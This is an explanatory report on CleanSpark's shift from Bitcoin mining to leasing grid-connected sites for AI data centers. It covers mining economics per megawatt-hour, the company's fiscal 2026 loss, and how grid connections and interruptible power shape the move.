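# CleanSpark's shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data center hosting

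## How Bitcoin mining and data center leasing turn power into income

CleanSpark is a US company that only mined Bitcoin until October 2025, when it began offering its land and grid power to companies that need artificial intelligence (AI) data centers. In July 2026 it announced a 20-year lease of its site in Sandersville, Georgia, to an unnamed technology company for about $6.6 billion in total (CleanSpark, 2026). It expects to start handing over space there in late 2027. Mining therefore still brought in all its operating revenue in fiscal 2026, the year to September 30, and the company lost $987 million, according to *Bitcoin miner CleanSpark swings to $987 million annual loss* (Baird, 2026).

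In *Can bitcoin miners use AI bottlenecks to their advantage?*, Harper (2025) reviewed the leading listed miners in June 2025 and found that only four, including CleanSpark, had not yet moved into AI. CleanSpark's case is relevant to other miners because they also own working grid connections and have to decide what to run on them. That decision depends on how much income each use brings in per unit of electricity, and on how steady that income is.

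A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy.

### What the Bitcoin network pays for

Miners, rather than a bank or company, add transactions to Bitcoin's ledger. They compete to add each new batch, known as a block, and the winner collects newly created bitcoin plus the fees users attached to their payments. To compete, a mining machine combines the block's data with an arbitrary number, runs the result through a fixed formula called a hash function, and checks whether the output falls below a target. It almost never does, so the machine changes the number and tries again. Each attempt has the same tiny chance of success, so a machine that has run for a week is no closer to winning than one just switched on.

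Hashrate is the number of attempts per second. A terahash per second (TH/s) is a trillion attempts, a petahash per second (PH/s) is 1,000 TH/s, and an exahash per second (EH/s), the unit used for whole companies, is 1,000 PH/s. The chips in mining machines can do only this calculation, so a miner cannot use its existing machines for AI work.

The block subsidy, which is newly created bitcoin, started at 50 BTC and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It is now 3.125 BTC, and *Hashprice*, a guide from the mining services firm Luxor, puts the next halving in April 2028. Fees add little to the subsidy. Over the 144 blocks (about a day) up to November 30, 2026, miners earned 453.25 BTC, of which only 3.25 BTC came from fees, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026). Unless fees grow enormously, the 2028 halving will cut the network's payout in bitcoin by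 almost half.

The network also limits how fast miners can collect. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software resets the difficulty, which is how hard the target is to hit, to keep blocks arriving about ten minutes apart. If miners have added machines and blocks have come too fast, difficulty rises. The daily payout therefore stays near 450 BTC however many machines are running, and a miner that expands mostly takes income from other miners. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the reset of November 27, 2026, cut the bitcoin paid per unit of hashrate by 7.08%, though the machines used as much electricity as before.

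Hashprice, a term Luxor coined in 2019, is the expected revenue from 1 PH/s of hashrate over a day. It equals the bitcoin the network pays out in a day, divided by the network's total hashrate and multiplied by the price of bitcoin. On November 30, the network paid out about 453 BTC across roughly 1.04 million PH/s, and bitcoin's price was $58,918, so hashprice was about $25.7 per PH/s per day. Most miners can expect to earn close to this amount without winning blocks themselves, because they join pools that share rewards, and most pools use the same formula to pay them.

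### Revenue per megawatt-hour

A Bitcoin mine needs little besides machines and electricity. For the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues surveyed 49 firms that together ran nearly half the network's hashrate in 2024. Electricity made up over 80% of the firms' cash running costs, at a median price of $45 per MWh, or $55.5 with other charges. Cash costs exclude the price of the machines, which is a large omission because mining hardware becomes outdated quickly. The researchers estimated that it became 24% more efficient in the year to June 2024.

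Since electricity dominates, the useful measure is how much a mine earns from each MWh. It depends on hashprice and on the machine's efficiency, which manufacturers give in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine needs for a trillion attempts:

*revenue per MWh = hashprice ÷ (0.024 × efficiency in J/TH)*

The 0.024 only converts units. A watt is a joule per second, so at 16 J/TH a machine draws 16 watts for each TH/s. At that rate, 1 PH/s draws 16 kilowatts, or 384 kilowatt-hours (0.384 MWh) over 24 hours. If hashprice is $40, the mine earns $40 from that 0.384 MWh, or about $104 per MWh. After paying the survey's median power price of $45 per MWh, it has about $59 left for staff, repairs, interest and the next generation of machines.

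A hashprice of $40 was realistic when CleanSpark began its shift. Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025) gives an average of $39.82 for November 2025. Hashprice had fallen to about $30.6 by the month of the Sandersville lease, according to the investment firm VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), and *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reported $19.04 on December 6. The table applies the formula at these hashprices to a 16 J/TH machine and to the two models Belov compared, Bitmain's newer S21 XP (13.5 J/TH) and older S19K Pro (23 J/TH).

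| Date | Hashprice | Revenue per MWh, S21 XP | Revenue per MWh, 16 J/TH | Revenue per MWh, S19K Pro | Source of hashprice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 (average) | $39.82 | $123 | $104 | $72 | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-July 2026 | $30.6 | $94 | $80 | $55 | VanEck |
| November 30, 2026 | $25.7 | $79 | $67 | $47 | CoinLab |
| December 6, 2026 | $19.04 | $59 | $50 | $34 | Belov |

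For the 16 J/TH machine, revenue per MWh roughly halved in a little over a year, and the margin after paying $45 per MWh for power fell from about $59 to under $5. A miner's power bill doesn't fall when bitcoin's price does, so a moderate drop in hashprice can eliminate most of the profit.

The last row needs some care because it is a single spot reading and, with difficulty unchanged since November 27, implies a bitcoin price of about $44,000, a quarter below the November 30 price. Even at the November 30 hashprice, the older machine earns barely enough to pay for electricity at the median price, before any other cost.

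The formula also shows that a mine should switch off when the grid price rises above revenue per MWh, because running the machines then loses money and stopping them forfeits only the income for those hours. Neumueller and colleagues found that the firms they surveyed had held back 888 gigawatt-hours of consumption in 2023. This flexibility suits mines to interruptible power, which a utility sells for less because it may cut the supply when the grid is short. Firm power, which the utility commits to supply at all times, costs more.

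### Three ways to sell power to AI users

AI computing runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that cost far more per MW than mining machines. A company with a powered site can buy the chips itself or let someone else buy them, and most of the difference in risk comes from that choice.

The simplest arrangement is a lease. The landlord provides the land, grid connection and building, and the tenant installs its own computers and pays rent whether or not it uses them. Nazar Khan, chief operating officer of the rival miner TeraWulf, told Harper that a "powered shell", the most basic version, in which the tenant also installs the cooling, costs the landlord a couple of million dollars per MW. TeraWulf's own AI buildings cost $7–8 million per MW, while its customer was spending $30–40 million per MW on GPUs and related equipment. The tenant therefore pays most of the upfront cost,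 and bears the loss if its chips become outdated or AI prices fall.

CleanSpark chose this model, using a triple-net lease, under which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and running costs on top of the rent. Landlords usually report their results as net operating income (NOI), which is rent minus the direct costs of running the property, before interest, depreciation and tax. CleanSpark expects NOI of about $330 million a year at Sandersville, nearly 100% of the rent, which makes sense only if the tenant also pays for electricity. Because NOI excludes the cost of borrowing to build, a landlord with heavy debt can have a high NOI but little left after paying interest.

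The landlord bears the risks of construction and of depending on one customer. Lease income is steady once the building is working but quite uncertain before then. CleanSpark warned in its announcement that if it misses the lease's milestones, the tenant may be entitled to reduced rent or may end the lease.

In colocation with services, the operator has more to do. It runs the building day to day, keeps power and cooling working, and often sells space to several customers on shorter contracts. The customers still buy the chips. They may pay for metered electricity or pay one price that includes it. If the price includes electricity, the operator earns less when power prices rise. The operator also bears the cost of empty space and of any outage it has promised to prevent.

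People in the industry use these labels loosely. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, also applies "colocation" to powered shells. It more usefully distinguishes projects by tenant. Hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run very large cloud computing operations, tend to have stronger credit, sign longer leases and move out less often, so lenders find their projects easier to finance. Projects leased to neoclouds, newer companies that rent out GPU capacity, are harder to finance because the rent depends on a young business continuing to find customers.

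A miner can also become a neocloud, buying GPUs, paying for power and selling computing time, as IREN and Hive have done. There is demand for this, with neoclouds handling roughly a third of AI workloads, according to Philpot's *Neoclouds Explained*. Harper estimated revenue of more than $10 million per MW a year, compared with $1–4 million for hosting other companies' equipment. But by Khan's figures, the building and chips together cost roughly $37–48 million per MW, so even at $10 million a year, the operator would need about four or five years of revenue to recover the outlay, before paying for power or staff. The operator also bears the whole loss if rental prices fall or the chips sit idle. Of the three models, this one looks most like mining because the owner again holds expensive machines that age while the price of their output fluctuates.

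### Comparing a megawatt of rent with a megawatt of mining

An AI site has two capacity figures, and confusing them makes leases look better than they are. Gross capacity is all the power the site can draw from the grid, including what goes to cooling and electrical losses. Critical IT load is the part that reaches the tenant's computers, and landlords usually base rent on it. Sandersville has about 250 MW of gross capacity and 175 MW of critical IT load, or 70%. TeraWulf's *Our Sites* lists 480 MW of gross capacity and 401 MW of critical IT load, or about 84%, for a former aluminum smelter in Kentucky that TeraWulf is converting for the AI company Anthropic.

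In June 2025, Harper compared the miner Core Scientific's 12-year hosting deal with the neocloud CoreWeave, worth about $1.4 million a year per MW of critical IT load, to a Bitmain S21 machine, which earned $1.1 million a year per MW at the hashprice of the time. At Sandersville's ratio of critical IT load to gross capacity, the hosting deal would bring in about $1 million a year per MW of gross capacity, slightly less than mining. After power costs, though, hosting earns more. A mine that pays $45 per MWh spends about $0.4 million a year on each MW, which leaves $0.7 million. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners are transforming into AI utilities based on math* points out that a landlord whose tenant pays for power keeps most of the rent.

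Hosting had a modest lead in mid-2025. Most of today's gap opened later, when hashprice collapsed but contracted rents did not. This comparison excludes the cost of the building, which is much lower for mining.

### What a mine already has, and what it must build

Bitcoin mining and data center leasing both need land, a substation (the equipment that steps high-voltage grid power down to a usable level) and a contract with a power supplier. All three are slow to get. The Energy Mag's *Who Owns the Stack* (2026) describes the grid connection as often the hardest and slowest part of a new site, which is why buyers have sought old aluminum smelters as well as Bitcoin mines.

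Little else carries over from mining to AI hosting. Khan put the cost of a mining facility at about $500,000 per MW, roughly a fifteenth of what TeraWulf spends on an AI building. A mine can be a row of sheds or containers with fans, because a failure loses only the income from the machines that stopped. During a large AI job, one failed part can hold up thousands of expensive chips, so tenants want redundancy, meaning spare power and cooling equipment that takes over when something breaks. The building also needs batteries and generators for when the grid fails. *Bitcoin Miners Pivot to AI Data Centers* (2025), a trade guide, says that AI clusters draw power in spikes that differ from a mine's pattern, so operators have to change how they balance the load.

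AI sites also need high-capacity fiber, because customers move large amounts of data in and out, while a mine sends very little. Cooling needs vary by tenant. Tyler Page, chief executive of the miner Cipher, told Harper that one prospective tenant wanted full evaporative cooling and another wanted the opposite. He concluded that it made more sense to wait for a tenant to sign before building. A miner can therefore have land and power ready for years and still have most of the construction left to do when it finds a customer.

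The power contract may also need to change. Companies often advertise contracted power, the amount a utility or grid operator has agreed to supply, whether or not it is being delivered yet. Some of it may be interruptible. A mine can stop for an afternoon at little cost, but a tenant running AI services around the clock will generally want firm power, or enough on-site generators to cover interruptions.

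## CleanSpark's mining business from 2020 to the losses of fiscal 2026

CleanSpark began as an energy company, and from 2014 it helped homes and businesses produce and manage their own electricity, partly through microgrids, which are small local networks of generators, batteries and controls that can run apart from the main grid. It entered Bitcoin mining in 2020 by buying ATL Data Center, which had a hashrate of 0.2 EH/s, about 0.1% of the network's total at the time, according to Spears (2025), in *Inside CleanSpark’s FY 2025 earnings call*. By fiscal 2023, almost all of CleanSpark's reported revenue came from Bitcoin.

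Five years after that first purchase, CleanSpark operated 50 EH/s, or 4.5% of the network. Its hashrate had grown 250-fold, but its share of the network had grown only 45-fold because other miners were expanding too. The block subsidy also halved in April 2024, so CleanSpark's expected output rose only 22-fold, from roughly 0.9 BTC a day to about 20.

### Buying small sites in downturns

Much of this growth came from buying sites that other miners had already connected to the grid, mostly in Georgia. Bitcoin's price collapsed in 2022, leaving many miners short of cash. That year CleanSpark bought a mine in Washington, Georgia, for $16.2 million, as well as the Sandersville site. In 2024, when the halving strained miners' finances again, it bought five more Georgia sites totaling 60 MW, an average of only 12 MW each.

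Small sites suit mining because each machine works independently. A thousand machines spread over five towns earn as much as a thousand in one building if power costs the same. CleanSpark could also move machines between sites, so it could buy a site for its power and then install more efficient machines.

CleanSpark bought sites cheaply, but its machines were still costly. In fiscal 2024 it wrote down its fixed assets by $197 million, on top of $155 million of ordinary depreciation (CleanSpark, 2025). By fiscal 2025, it was also paying a substantial premium for some of its growth. That year, in which it took over the rival miner GRIID, its goodwill rose from $8 million to $132 million. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets.

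### Why CleanSpark stayed with Bitcoin

Most of the leading listed miners had moved into AI by June 2025. That August, CleanSpark was still introducing itself to investors as "America's Bitcoin Miner," according to AllMind's transcript, *CLSK Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

CleanSpark had good financial reasons to stay in mining. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs (mostly electricity) but before depreciation and overheads, was about 56% in fiscal 2024 and 55% in fiscal 2025, and revenue doubled between the two years. Based on the figures available in mid-2025, hosting AI computers earned only modestly more per MW than mining and required a far more expensive building.

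Most of CleanSpark's sites were also too small for large AI tenants. Matt Schultz, who returned as chief executive in August 2025, told investors in February 2026 that the company had historically assembled many sites of under 100 MW. Until late 2025, Sandersville was the only site large enough for a hyperscaler, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Q1FY26 CLSK Earnings Transcript* (2026). At most sites, the realistic alternative to mining was therefore probably hosting a smaller customer with weaker credit.

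Mining also had advantages with utilities. Schultz said a mine can begin buying power in about six months, while an AI campus takes two or three years to build. A mine can also shut down on request. Spears reports that CleanSpark's managers described a conversation with a Georgia utility executive who needed customers able to give power back for about 120 hours a year. Shutting down for that long, 1.4% of the year, costs a miner little and can earn it a better rate.

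Schultz also argued on the February 2026 call that latecomers to AI hosting had an advantage. He said that early leases had carried harsh penalties, with some landlords losing significant revenue for each day they delivered late, and that terms had since become more balanced. He may be right, but CleanSpark had already begun its shift and had not yet signed a lease, so he had a strong incentive to present the delay as an advantage.

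CleanSpark kept much of the bitcoin it mined, so both its revenue and the value of its savings depended on bitcoin's price. Shareholders who wanted exposure to Bitcoin may have liked this, but it was a large weakness of the pure-mining strategy. If the price fell, the company would have less revenue to pay its power bills, and its savings would lose value at the same time.

### What made fiscal 2025 profitable

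The strategy looked very successful in the year to September 2025. CleanSpark reported revenue of $766.3 million and net income of $364.5 million, after losses of $138 million in fiscal 2023 and $146 million in fiscal 2024. Its hashrate passed 50 EH/s, and it mined 7,873 BTC and finished the year with about 13,000 BTC.

However, the profit came from holding bitcoin. When CleanSpark mines a coin, it records revenue at that day's price. If it keeps the coin, it records later price changes as gains or losses on its income statement. In fiscal 2025 these gains came to $518 million, including $92 million on bitcoin it had pledged to lenders as collateral. Income before tax was $404 million, so without the gains CleanSpark would have lost about $114 million.

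The cost of each coin explains why. CleanSpark put its marginal cost of mining one bitcoin at under $43,000, Spears notes, which looks very comfortable beside average revenue of about $97,300 per coin. But marginal cost leaves out most of what a miner spends. Dividing the year's expenses by the 7,873 BTC mined gives:

| Fiscal 2025 expense | Total | Per bitcoin mined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct costs, mostly power | $343 million | $43,600 |
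| Depreciation and amortization | $348 million | $44,200 |
| Payroll, professional fees and administration | $171 million | $21,700 |
| Total | $862 million | $109,500 |

On this measure, CleanSpark spent about $12,000 more on each bitcoin than it earned from mining it, in a year when prices were high. Some of the overheads were unusual, including roughly $25 million connected with the previous chief executive's departure, but excluding that $25 million lowers the total by only about $3,200 per bitcoin.

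Before depreciation, which isn't a cash payment, mining brought in about $250 million more than direct costs and overheads, and that money could pay for expansion. But mining machines become outdated in a few years, so a miner that treats all of this cash as profit will eventually have an uncompetitive fleet.

### The $987 million loss

In fiscal 2026, CleanSpark's revenue fell by about 25% to about $577 million, and the company lost $987.1 million. The changes in the value of its bitcoin for the first three quarters come from the company's results, either directly or by subtraction from the half-year totals that CleanSpark (2026) published in May. The fourth-quarter figure is an estimate, explained below.

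| Quarter | Revenue | Gain or loss on bitcoin held | Net income or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | $181 million | −$350 million | −$379 million |
| January–March 2026 | $136 million | −$263 million | −$378 million |
| April–June 2026 | $138 million | −$133 million | −$240 million |
| July–September 2026 | $121 million | about +$345 million | +$10 million |
| Fiscal 2026 | $577 million | about −$400 million | −$987 million |

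CleanSpark (2026) reported that the fall in bitcoin's price accounted for $746 million of losses over the first nine months, or about three-quarters of the net loss to that point. That share does not hold for the full year, because bitcoin's price recovered sharply over the summer. It ended September near $83,600, according to CoinLab's *CleanSpark posts $987M annual loss, may sell BTC above output* (2026). At that price CleanSpark's 13,530 BTC were worth about $1.13 billion, up from $815 million for its holdings at the end of June, even though it had sold about 400 BTC more than it mined. That implies a gain of about $345 million for the quarter.

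Another calculation gives a similar answer. CoinLab, drawing on the November earnings call, attributes about two-thirds of the swing from fiscal 2025's profit to fiscal 2026's loss to the revaluation of bitcoin. Two-thirds of the $1.35 billion swing is about $900 million. Fiscal 2025's revaluation gain accounts for $518 million of that, which leaves a revaluation loss of about $380 million in fiscal 2026.

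Falling bitcoin prices account for only about 40% of the $987 million loss. The other roughly $600 million came from the rest of the business.

That remainder also appears to include a large charge in the fourth quarter. Without the bitcoin revaluation, CleanSpark lost about $107 million in April–June and around $335 million in July–September. Lower revenue explains only $17 million of the difference. A write-down of older machines, like the one in fiscal 2024, would be a natural explanation, though a tax charge could also have contributed. The fourth quarter's small profit is therefore poor evidence that mining had recovered.

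Overheads, which include payroll, professional fees and administration, also rose, to $149 million in the first nine months from $101 million a year earlier. Gary Vecchiarelli, the chief financial officer, had told investors to expect increases as the company pursued AI, so some of this spending went to the new business while mining still supplied all the revenue. In April–June, mining brought in $52.5 million after direct costs, which was less than the $53.2 million spent on overheads.

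### Price, difficulty and output

Mining revenue is the number of coins mined multiplied by their price. Baird reported that revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 was 46% lower than a year earlier. CleanSpark mined 1,708 BTC that quarter, at an average price of about $70,800. In the same quarter of 2025, revenue of $224 million at a bitcoin price of about $111,700 implies output of roughly 2,000 BTC. The price therefore fell by about 37% and output by about 15%, so the lower price accounts for roughly three-quarters of the decline in revenue.

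Output fell because CleanSpark ran slightly less hashrate and rising mining difficulty meant each unit of hashrate earned fewer coins. The company had forecast 57 EH/s by the end of 2025, but Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives a range of 47.1–50 EH/s for the October–December quarter. Hashrate was 47.3 EH/s by the next quarter, according to Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

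The effect of mining difficulty is clearest in October–December 2025, before the worst of the price fall. CleanSpark earned almost $100,000 per bitcoin, up from $84,000 a year earlier, and mined about the same number of coins, but its gross margin fell from about 57% to 47%. Vecchiarelli attributed the decline mainly to the rise in difficulty. Power also cost more, at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 4.9.

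Once Bitcoin's price also dropped, a larger fleet could no longer keep revenue from falling. CleanSpark's average monthly hashrate in January–March 2026 was 18% higher than a year before, but its revenue was 25% lower because revenue per unit of hashrate had fallen by about 36%.

### CleanSpark's margin per megawatt-hour

CleanSpark earned an estimated $105 in revenue per MWh its mining machines used in October–December 2025. Its fleet needed 16.07 J/TH in late 2025. At a hashrate of 48.5 EH/s, the middle of the range for the quarter, the machines would draw about 780 MW, or 1.72 million MWh over 2,208 hours. The estimate divides the quarter's revenue of $181.2 million by that energy use.

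Direct costs of $95.6 million work out to just under the 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour that Vecchiarelli gave for power. The estimate of energy use is therefore about right, and nearly all of CleanSpark's direct costs must be electricity. Its power cost about the same as the median in the Cambridge survey.

The table repeats the calculation for the other quarters. It assumes that efficiency stayed at 16.07 J/TH and that hashrate held at 47.3 EH/s after March 2026. Amounts are rounded.

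| Quarter | Revenue per MWh | Direct costs per MWh | Margin per MWh | Depreciation per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | $126 | $55 | $71 | $61 |
| October–December 2025 | $105 | $56 | $50 | $62 |
| January–March 2026 | $83 | $50 | $33 | $71 |
| April–June 2026 | $83 | $51 | $32 | $67 |
| July–September 2026 | $72 | – | – | – |

The 2026 margins in the table are probably a little low. CleanSpark cut its fleet from over 266,000 machines to 224,473 between September 2025 and March 2026 but lost only about 5% of its hashrate, so it was presumably retiring its weakest models and using less electricity than assumed in the table. If it was still paying $56 per MWh, the January–March margin would have been about $37. For July–September 2026, direct costs of $51–56 per MWh would leave a margin of roughly $16–21.

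Even with those adjustments, the margin more than halved within a year. In the summer of 2025 it exceeded depreciation by about $10 per MWh, before overheads. From October it no longer covered depreciation. CleanSpark could still pay its power bills from mining, but it wasn't earning enough to replace the machines.

Conditions worsened after the fiscal year ended. At the December 6 hashprice, CleanSpark's fleet would earn about $49 per MWh, less than the company was paying for power a year earlier. If hashprice stayed there, the company would have to switch off its less efficient machines or find cheaper electricity.

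The NOI that CleanSpark expects from the Sandersville lease works out to about $150 for every MWh the site could draw, more than twice its mining margin in the summer of 2025 and over four times the margin in early 2026. But the rent also has to cover the much higher cost of the building.

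## Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the scarcity of grid power

An AI tenant will pay more for a site's power than a mine can earn from it only if the tenant has trouble getting power elsewhere. Matt Schultz, CleanSpark's chief executive, has used Cheyenne, Wyoming, to argue that even the richest companies struggle to get power. In October 2025 he told CNBC that CleanSpark had recently beaten Microsoft, a company worth more than 600 times as much, to a 100 MW site there (Newsio, *Why bitcoin miner CleanSpark beat Microsoft for Wyoming AI data center deal*, 2025, a repost of the CNBC story).

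### What CleanSpark bought in Cheyenne

CleanSpark entered Wyoming in September 2024 by buying two properties. One was a Chinese-owned crypto mine about a mile from F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles. In May, President Biden had ordered its owner, MineOne, to shut it down and sell it on national security grounds. The other was a 30 MW site in a business park. Jean (2024), in *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base*, reported that the two had a combined 75 MW, which leaves about 45 MW for the MineOne site.

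Zach Bradford, then chief executive, told state legislators that CleanSpark had spent a little over $25 million so far. He expected it to spend another $40–50 million on infrastructure within three to six months, and then at least $100 million on mining machines. Excluding the machines, that comes to roughly $0.9–1 million per MW, about twice what TeraWulf's Nazar Khan gave as the cost of a mining facility. The difference may be because CleanSpark planned to cool the machines at the 30 MW site by immersing them in fluid.

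When CleanSpark bought the first site, it had signed contracts for the full 75 MW and was already trying to get more power there, which it did within about a year. The Bitcoin Pulse (2025), a blog that summarized the company's annual report that November, lists two operating sites in Wyoming with 110 MW.

### Did CleanSpark beat Microsoft?

Schultz told CNBC that CleanSpark won because of speed, since a proper AI data center takes three to six years and a Bitcoin mine about six months. A utility earns little from spare capacity until someone uses it. A 100 MW customer that started two and a half years earlier and ran constantly would buy an extra 2.2 million MWh, worth nearly $120 million at the average of 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour that CleanSpark paid across its sites in the six months to March 2026.

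The logic is sound, but the claim that Microsoft wanted the same power appears to rest on Schultz's word alone. CNBC attributed it to him. *Blockchain expansion with CleanSpark*, from the local utility Black Hills Energy, welcomes CleanSpark without mentioning Microsoft or any contest. Jean doesn't mention Microsoft either, and describes the MineOne deal as the purchase of an existing mine from an owner who had to sell. That doesn't sound much like a city choosing between two bidders. Microsoft may have wanted the other site, or the 35 MW that CleanSpark added later.

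Microsoft wanted power in the area. It has had data centers in Cheyenne since 2012, according to AP's *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center* (2025), and Microsoft's *Cheyenne datacenter expansion update* (2026) describes plans for more. If Microsoft did lose 100 MW to CleanSpark, the loss didn't make it leave Cheyenne. Meta had also announced an $800 million data center there, and in July 2025 the mayor said that another developer would soon build one that used more electricity than all the homes in Wyoming combined.

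The two companies may also have wanted different products. Black Hills has a special rate, the Blockchain Interruptible Service tariff, for blockchain companies that use at least 10 MW, and Black Hills Energy (2022) announced the first customer under it in June 2022. The utility's article on CleanSpark describes this rate but doesn't give the terms of CleanSpark's contract. If CleanSpark's power is interruptible, Black Hills could have sold it to a miner without having enough firm power for Microsoft. Cheyenne would then be good evidence that miners can get power that is hard to sell to anyone else, but weak evidence that they hold power hyperscalers want.

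### How a large user gets a grid connection

A company that wants 100 MW can't simply order it. Procedures vary between utilities, but they generally involve four steps.

1. **Request.** The company tells the utility where it wants to connect, how much power it needs and how quickly its use will grow. It usually pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land.
2. **Study.** Engineers add the new user to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload or the voltage would drop too far, including when another major piece of equipment has failed. They also have to consider whether there are enough power plants to meet demand at its peak.
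3. **Upgrades.** If the study finds a problem, the utility works out what it must build, which might be a transformer, a new substation or many miles of high-voltage line. The company signs an agreement and typically pays for some of the work or guarantees its cost. Then the utility has to order equipment, get permits and build.
4. **Energization.** The utility tests the connection and switches it on, often supplying part of the power first and the rest as further upgrades finish.

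CleanSpark's site in Washington, Georgia, has 86 MW of live power that can earn money now. At the request of its power suppliers, CleanSpark has also submitted a study for up to 500 MW more, Schultz said in August 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *CleanSpark, Inc. FQ3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That addition depends on what the engineers find.

The AI buildout slowed the process at several points. A single AI campus can need as much power as a small city, so it is more likely to require new lines and power plants. Utilities also receive many more requests at once. If two projects request the same spare capacity, the study for one depends on whether the other goes ahead, and engineers may have to redo their work if one withdraws.

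In November 2025 ERCOT, which runs the grid that serves most of Texas, was tracking about 226 GW of requests from large users, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. Data centers accounted for more than 70% of the 226 GW. ERCOT's record for total demand is about 85.5 GW. In August 2026 the governor ordered an audit of data center projects seeking connections, which delayed decisions further. When an analyst asked Schultz how long it would take, he said "we don't know".

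Construction adds years for projects that need major grid upgrades. The International Energy Agency reported in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. A developer can build a data center in two or three years, so the grid often determines when it opens.

However, far less will be built than the requests suggest. A developer may apply in several places for a single project. Schultz described people who had put a deposit on land near a transmission line and applied for a connection but didn't have the money to go further. CleanSpark's own figures give a sense of how many projects don't go ahead. In August 2026 it was examining 6.5–7 GW of possible projects but had only 1.8 GW under contract. Speculative requests still delay serious ones, because the utility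 has to study them before it can tell the difference.

### Why a utility may prefer a miner

Utilities build their grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, usually on very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. The rest of the time, they have spare capacity. A new customer that runs constantly adds to the peak, so the utility may need another power plant to serve it, while one that shuts down during those hours can use the spare capacity without adding to the peak.

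In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much difference this could make. They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They treated each region's highest past demand as the most its system could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below that limit.

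If the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, the existing system could serve 76 GW of new demand, about a tenth of US peak demand. At 1%, it could serve 126 GW. In the 0.25% case, the interruptions would be spread over about 85 hours a year. Since 0.25% of maximum annual consumption equals about 22 hours at full power, users would need to cut their power by about a quarter on average during those 85 hours.

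Miners can easily offer more than this. Schultz gave the example of a mine that agrees to 90 hours of interruptions a year. A mine that shuts down completely for that long gives up about 1% of its annual consumption, the same share as in the study's 126 GW case. It can also shut down within minutes, since its machines lose no work when they stop.

The study is only a first estimate of whether a region has enough generation at peak demand. It doesn't assess whether the lines to a particular site can carry the power, so a mine that would cause no trouble for the region could still overload its local substation. The results are a reason to study flexible users differently, but they don't show that any given site could skip the wait.

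Schultz's best-known example of flexibility is CleanSpark's response to Hurricane Helene, which hit Georgia in September 2024. He told CNBC that the storm damaged a substation and that CleanSpark shut down its machines so the power could go elsewhere. "The lights came back on at the hospital within an hour," he said. CNBC described CleanSpark as sending energy back to the grid, which is a bit misleading because a mine doesn't generate electricity. Shutting it down leaves more power for other customers on whatever equipment still works.

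CleanSpark's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to regulators, confirms part of this story. The company's southeast Georgia sites shut down as the hurricane arrived. They were running at about 200 MW at the start of October and returned to their full 365 MW within the week, as the utility restored service to surrounding communities. This is consistent with Schultz's account, but also with the sites simply losing power in the storm. The filing's description of the shutdown includes nothing about a hospital, so that detail depends on Schultz's account.

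Ordinary power interruptions seem to have little effect on CleanSpark. It reported no significant curtailment in the six months to March 2026, when its machines ran more than 90% of the time.

### Can a miner pass its power on to an AI tenant?

Being able to switch off helps a miner get power, but it creates a problem when the miner wants to lease the site for AI. The utility may have approved the connection because the miner could switch off, and most AI tenants don't want to do that.

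Schultz said on the August 2026 call that when a new power plant opens, the utility sometimes sells its output as interruptible at first and makes it firm once the plant has proved reliable. CleanSpark can install mining equipment in under 90 days, pay for the power from the start, and buy enough adjoining land for a data center. Once the data center is ready, the power switches to the tenant and the mining equipment moves to another site.

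This seems like a sensible way to hold a place on the grid, but it works only if the utility converts the contract, and Schultz didn't name a site where that had happened. If the utility refuses, CleanSpark still has a mine, but that is of little benefit at the hashprices of late 2026.

A tenant could also accept interruptible power and cover the gaps itself. Schultz told CNBC that many AI agreements require 99.99999% uptime, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. Even 99.99% allows only 53 minutes, far less than the 90 hours in his example. AI data centers usually have backup generators anyway, but running them for 90 hours burns more fuel and adds wear, and air-quality permits often limit their use.

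Some AI work is more flexible than these contracts suggest. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) tested software that slows less urgent jobs on a cluster of 256 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona. The software cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while keeping more urgent jobs within their performance limits. That is close to the average cut in the Duke study's 0.25% case. The test was small, and a miner can cut far more than 25%. But if large AI operators can do the same, they will be able to offer utilities much of what miners offer now and won't need a miner to hold the power for them.

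### What the 1.8 GW consists of

In July 2025 Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, said miners were the only place to get both power and size, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025). This was an exaggeration, because larger data center providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were building plenty of data centers without miners. Knoblauch himself noted that they hadn't yet made similar deals. Harry Sudock, CleanSpark's chief business officer, expects the industry to need on-site power plants as well, because even modest growth forecasts exceed what the grid can supply. His forecast supports the idea that grid power is scarce, but on-site plants would also give tenants another option if miners ask for too much.

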